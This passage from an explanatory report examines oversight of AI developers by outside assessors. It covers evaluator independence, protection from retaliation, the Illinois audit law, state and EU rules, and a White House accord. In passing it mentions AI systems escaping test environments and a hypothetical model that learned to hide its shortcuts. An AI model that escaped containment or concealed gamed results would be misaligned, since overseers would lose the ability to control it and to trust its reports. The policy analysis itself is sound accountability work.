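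The internal auditors' 12-month rule would fit easily into AEF-1 and catch many of the recent job changes that the checklist misses. AI assessors could also copy the government auditors' peer review without waiting for a regulator. For instance, METR could open one finished assessment a year to review by Transluce and publish the result. But the two belong to the same forum and share some personal ties, so a reviewer from outside the forum would be more convincing.

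The Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund warns evaluators against taking independence so far that they avoid the managers and staff of the programmes they examine. This supports embedding assessors, who can learn from a ten-minute conversation with an engineer what they might never find in the logs.

Strong sanctions don't prevent every breach. Arthur Andersen, the Enron auditor that Koivula and Tlaie cite as a warning, destroyed documents about its Enron work even though it had licences to lose. A US jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost most of its clients and stopped auditing public companies. An AI assessor that destroyed its transcripts would probably lose some trust and work, but in most places it has no equivalent licence to lose.

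### Whether AI assurance should become a profession

Licences and professional discipline require a profession, and AI assurance isn't one yet. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) studied what it would take to make it one. Their report, *Going pro?*, is a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and CDT, an American civil-liberties group. They interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training.

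The interviewees broadly agreed that the purpose of the work is to check claims about performance and risk by examining AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and how to apply it. Some wanted standards that would make the scope of an assessment clearer, while others found that standards in practice restrict what assessors examine and can conclude.

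Many supported certification, which recognises a person's competence, and accreditation, which recognises an organisation's, but they disagreed on who should award them. Some warned that certificates might not make assessors' methods consistent enough to improve the work. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since somebody who can assess a bank's lending model may know little about social media. They also want the industry to develop shared ethical norms, because formal rules won't cover every situation.

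Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements in a field, but they can't show how common each view is or whether certified assessors find more faults. Testing whether certified assessors find more would take an experiment, such as giving certified and uncertified teams the same agent with known faults and counting how many each team found. The experiment would be worth running before certification becomes compulsory, since a requirement that doesn't improve the work would only shrink an already small pool of assessors.

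The report also defines "third-party" assurance more strictly than most people in the field. A third party has no contract with the company it examines, while an outsider who does is a second party. By this definition, the firm that the developer hired to test the customer-service agent is a second party. So are many of the organisations that call themselves third-party evaluators, although Groves and colleagues admit that the line isn't always clear. An executive who reads "third-party assessment" should ask whether the assessor had a contract with the developer.

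### The September letter and protection from retaliation

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on September 18, 2026, with more than 100 signatories. By October it had more than 200, including a former OpenAI whistleblower, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). All signed in a personal capacity. Several run organisations that would benefit from the letter's terms, such as Transluce and AVERI, but others are academics with less to gain.

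The letter sets out five minimum conditions. One is the rule on independence that Accenture does not fully meet. The other four are:

- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and should be able to speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
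- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

A different open letter followed on October 13, and the two are easy to confuse because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed both. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the October letter. It concerns containment, or keeping AI systems with hacking abilities from escaping their test environments. The scientists want these systems initially cut off from outside networks, and they want an international body to set standards and register serious incidents.

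Retaliation against an assessor can mean a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a withheld invitation. The September letter calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. Charnock and colleagues likewise want every access agreement to include legal protections and a "safe harbor", a promise not to take action against an evaluator who follows the agreed rules. The idea is older than embedded evaluation. At an October 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers called for safe harbors for outside AI evaluators and pointed out that software security researchers already had legal protections.

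International development banks have faced a similar problem with their own evaluation units. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's criteria for judging these units' independence include who sets the rules on disclosing findings (the board, a committee or management) and whether the unit's budget is protected. Both criteria apply to an AI developer's internal safety team, whose managers can cut its budget after an unfavorable report without mentioning the report.

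Employees who want to go public may also lack legal protection. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks.'* reprinted their letter, which also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. Reporting F-07 might qualify for protection, since exposing customers' addresses may break privacy law, but an employee who reported that a model had learned to hide its shortcuts might not be able to name a law the company had broken.

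METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest announced protection for an outside assessor, because it gives the company no veto over findings. Reuters reports that Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but that METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding quietly.

The assessor of the customer-service agent could ask for terms like these, which are invented:

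> "The developer will pay the full fee on delivery, whatever the assessor finds. It will not sue the assessor or its staff for using methods in the agreed test plan or for conclusions they reached in good faith. It may end the assessor's access early only with 30 days' notice and written reasons, which the assessor may publish. The assessor may take any finding directly to the board's audit committee."

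A developer with a large legal department could still outlast a small nonprofit in court. The terms would protect the assessor better if a philanthropic or industry fund had agreed beforehand to pay its legal costs.

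## What the law requires of reports and auditors

Terms like these protect an assessor only if the developer agrees to them, but from January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will impose some of them on the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), this made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

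### The Illinois audit, step by step

The Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit duty applies only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These large developers must write, follow and publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

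F-07 falls far outside this definition. Even if one of the largest developers had built the customer-service agent, an Illinois auditor would have no duty to look for leaked addresses. A director who hears that a company "passed its AI safety audit" should ask which risks the audit covered.

Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the developer's framework, the reports it publishes with new models, its summaries of risks from internal use, and its public statements about risk. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't directly cover them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe the audit as covering compliance with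 the whole Act, but the Act's text doesn't support that reading.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so it couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit while it holds a stake, but OpenAI could. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

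The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. Nothing in the Act stops a developer from hiring a different auditor after a harsh report.

The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but it may restrict how the auditor takes notes, copies documents or removes them from the building. Strict limits would undermine traceability, because the auditor could have no records to support a conclusion it signed months earlier. Before accepting the job, the auditor should agree with the developer on who will keep the working papers and who may read them later.

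The lead auditor has to sign the final report, which must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts;
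- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed.

This would clearly improve on the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, which rarely covered conflicts of interest. But readers would also need to know which requests for information the developer refused, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to list them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer has to keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

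Directors also receive information from safety staff. Large developers must let these staff anonymously report serious dangers or violations of the Act, and must give whoever made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as quarterly "summaries", but the Act refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. This matters because managers could soften a complaint when summarising it.

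The whistleblower rules protect only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so they do not cover an outside auditor who loses a contract after an unwelcome report.

### Whether the state can see the full report

Law firms give different accounts of the state's access to the report. McDonald Hopkins writes in *Big tech, meet big oversight* that audits "must be submitted" to the agency and the attorney general, without mentioning redactions. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state gets the redacted version. DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

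The text of the Act supports DLA Piper. Even when officials request access to the report, the developer has to provide it only "with redactions". The Act also exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, but this doesn't give officials a right to demand one. The state could hold a full copy because a developer volunteered it or a court ordered the developer to hand it over during a lawsuit.

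Officials can make a narrower argument from the Act's wording, which allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A developer may need to remove a training method from a public website but not from a confidential copy for the attorney general. No court has tested this argument because the audit rules aren't in force yet. For now, developers decide first what the state can read about their compliance, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

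Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. A first fine would be no higher than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an audit with moderate assurance, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. It would still face bad publicity and a higher maximum fine for a later violation.

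### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. Both laws use the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois and require large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment" because neither state requires an audit. A developer could meet the requirement by describing a very limited role for third parties.

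The laws also differ in ways that affect what officials and boards learn. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but only 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in California's.

All three states let developers comply with certain rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster points out that only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits, so a federal standard without them couldn't replace its audit requirement.

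### What the EU requires, and what only signatories promise

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models and carry out and document adversarial testing, though their own staff can do all the testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

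The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks for more, but only from companies that sign it. A signatory must normally give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the company's reasons for releasing it, its risk assessments and its safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The company may redact this material only where national-security law requires it. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

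Signatories must also have qualified independent outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. They can also skip it if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often while assessors are scarce. A company that uses it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

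Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other adequate means. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta therefore still had to meet Article 55, but it hadn't committed under the code to bring in outside evaluators.

Illinois officials get the same kind of redacted report as the public. In the EU, the AI Office gets the full report, but signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

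The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times the Illinois limit for a first violation.

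The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The developer doesn't choose these experts, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that Illinois law allows.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. Companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in the Western Journal's *White House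 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*). The published commitments also don't specify what "independent" means, how much access an auditor gets, or whether the public will see any results.

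Even so, the accord marks a change in the administration's position. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

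This means a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use. The auditor could help write those standards, which might improve them, but it would then be checking its own advice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Role of outside assessors | Who gets the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | The state and the public, redacted | $1 million, then $3 million |
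| California SB 53 | In force | The developer describes how it uses them | The public, in the developer's own documents | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The developer describes how it uses them | The public, in the developer's own documents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement | None required, but the Commission can appoint experts | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
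| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Tests of the model, with two exceptions | The AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary | None of its own |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Assessment of internal controls | The board committee | None |

### Bills that could change this

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper adds that the federal government would license and oversee the auditors. They would then risk losing their licences, whereas they risk nothing under the Illinois law.

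The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a later House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has a section that would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would remove the Illinois audit requirement. However, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a document Trahan issued on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand. Under that version, the Illinois requirement would survive.

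*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators had also been negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AVERI, the institute Brundage runs, supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

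States are also still considering new AI rules. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations in November for safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

### A company can comply with a weak framework

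The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that it checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The Act lists ten topics a framework must address, including risk thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum for any of them.

Suppose two developers undergo the audit. Developer A promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend 20 days testing every new model, and that it will hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with a weapon. One year the biologists get only 15 days, so the auditor reports a material deviation. Developer B promises in its framework that staff will run "appropriate tests" and that executives will "consider" the results. The staff run one set of questions, the executives spend ten minutes on the score, and the auditor reports full compliance. A customer who reads only the two summaries will probably trust B more.

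The penalties add to the problem by giving A's lawyers a reason to recommend promising less next year, since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The Act limits this by requiring the company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification.

A compliance audit is still useful because it can show that a company broke a promise its customers relied on, which outsiders would struggle to discover. The frameworks are also public, so anyone can criticise B's vague wording. The auditor can assess B's internal controls in detail and might find that nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release.

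Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, an auditor would apparently have to check such statements, which could mean judging safety evidence as well as compliance. If B claims that its model poses "very low risk" on the strength of one set of questions, the auditor would have to judge that evidence to decide whether the claim is misleading. METR made this kind of judgement about the same claim in Anthropic's February risk report. Developers may argue for a narrower reading, and a developer that makes few claims would give its auditor little to check.

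The White House accord has the same weakness, because a control can operate as the company intended and still be inadequate. The EU's rules are less vulnerable because outside evaluators under the code test the model itself, and the Commission can require stronger safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk.

Whatever the law allows, the auditor's first page should separate the question of whether the developer followed its framework from the question of whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. For B, it could read: "The developer followed its framework. We did not assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The framework sets no test result that would stop a release."

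### Auditing without agreed standards

Critics also object that Illinois has ordered an audit before there is an agreed method for doing one. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

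Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, and some of the strongest calls for clearer rules come from firms that sell audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of another assessment firm criticises a "giant loophole" in the accord. Both firms could gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the risk of undercutting is real, because a firm that plans to spend four days on an "independent audit" can charge much less than one that plans to spend longer.

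The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Standards such as the Yellow Book explain how to gather evidence, stay independent and document the work. They don't establish how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many clean trials are enough before a release. AEF-1 doesn't either, because it covers the conditions under which assessors work.

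An auditor checking compliance can use the criteria in the developer's framework, without needing an agreed definition of "safe". This answers much of the objection, but it leaves in place the weakness that lets Developer B pass. If lawmakers want auditors to judge safety, they will need to provide criteria or let auditors choose and defend their own.

In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the law's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argues more broadly for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". That is a good reason not to wait for perfect standards, but it doesn't help an auditor decide what to do when a framework is vague. The timetable may help more, because auditors have until 2028 to agree on methods. From January 1, 2029, the state agency must also report every year and include any changes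 to the Act that it recommends.
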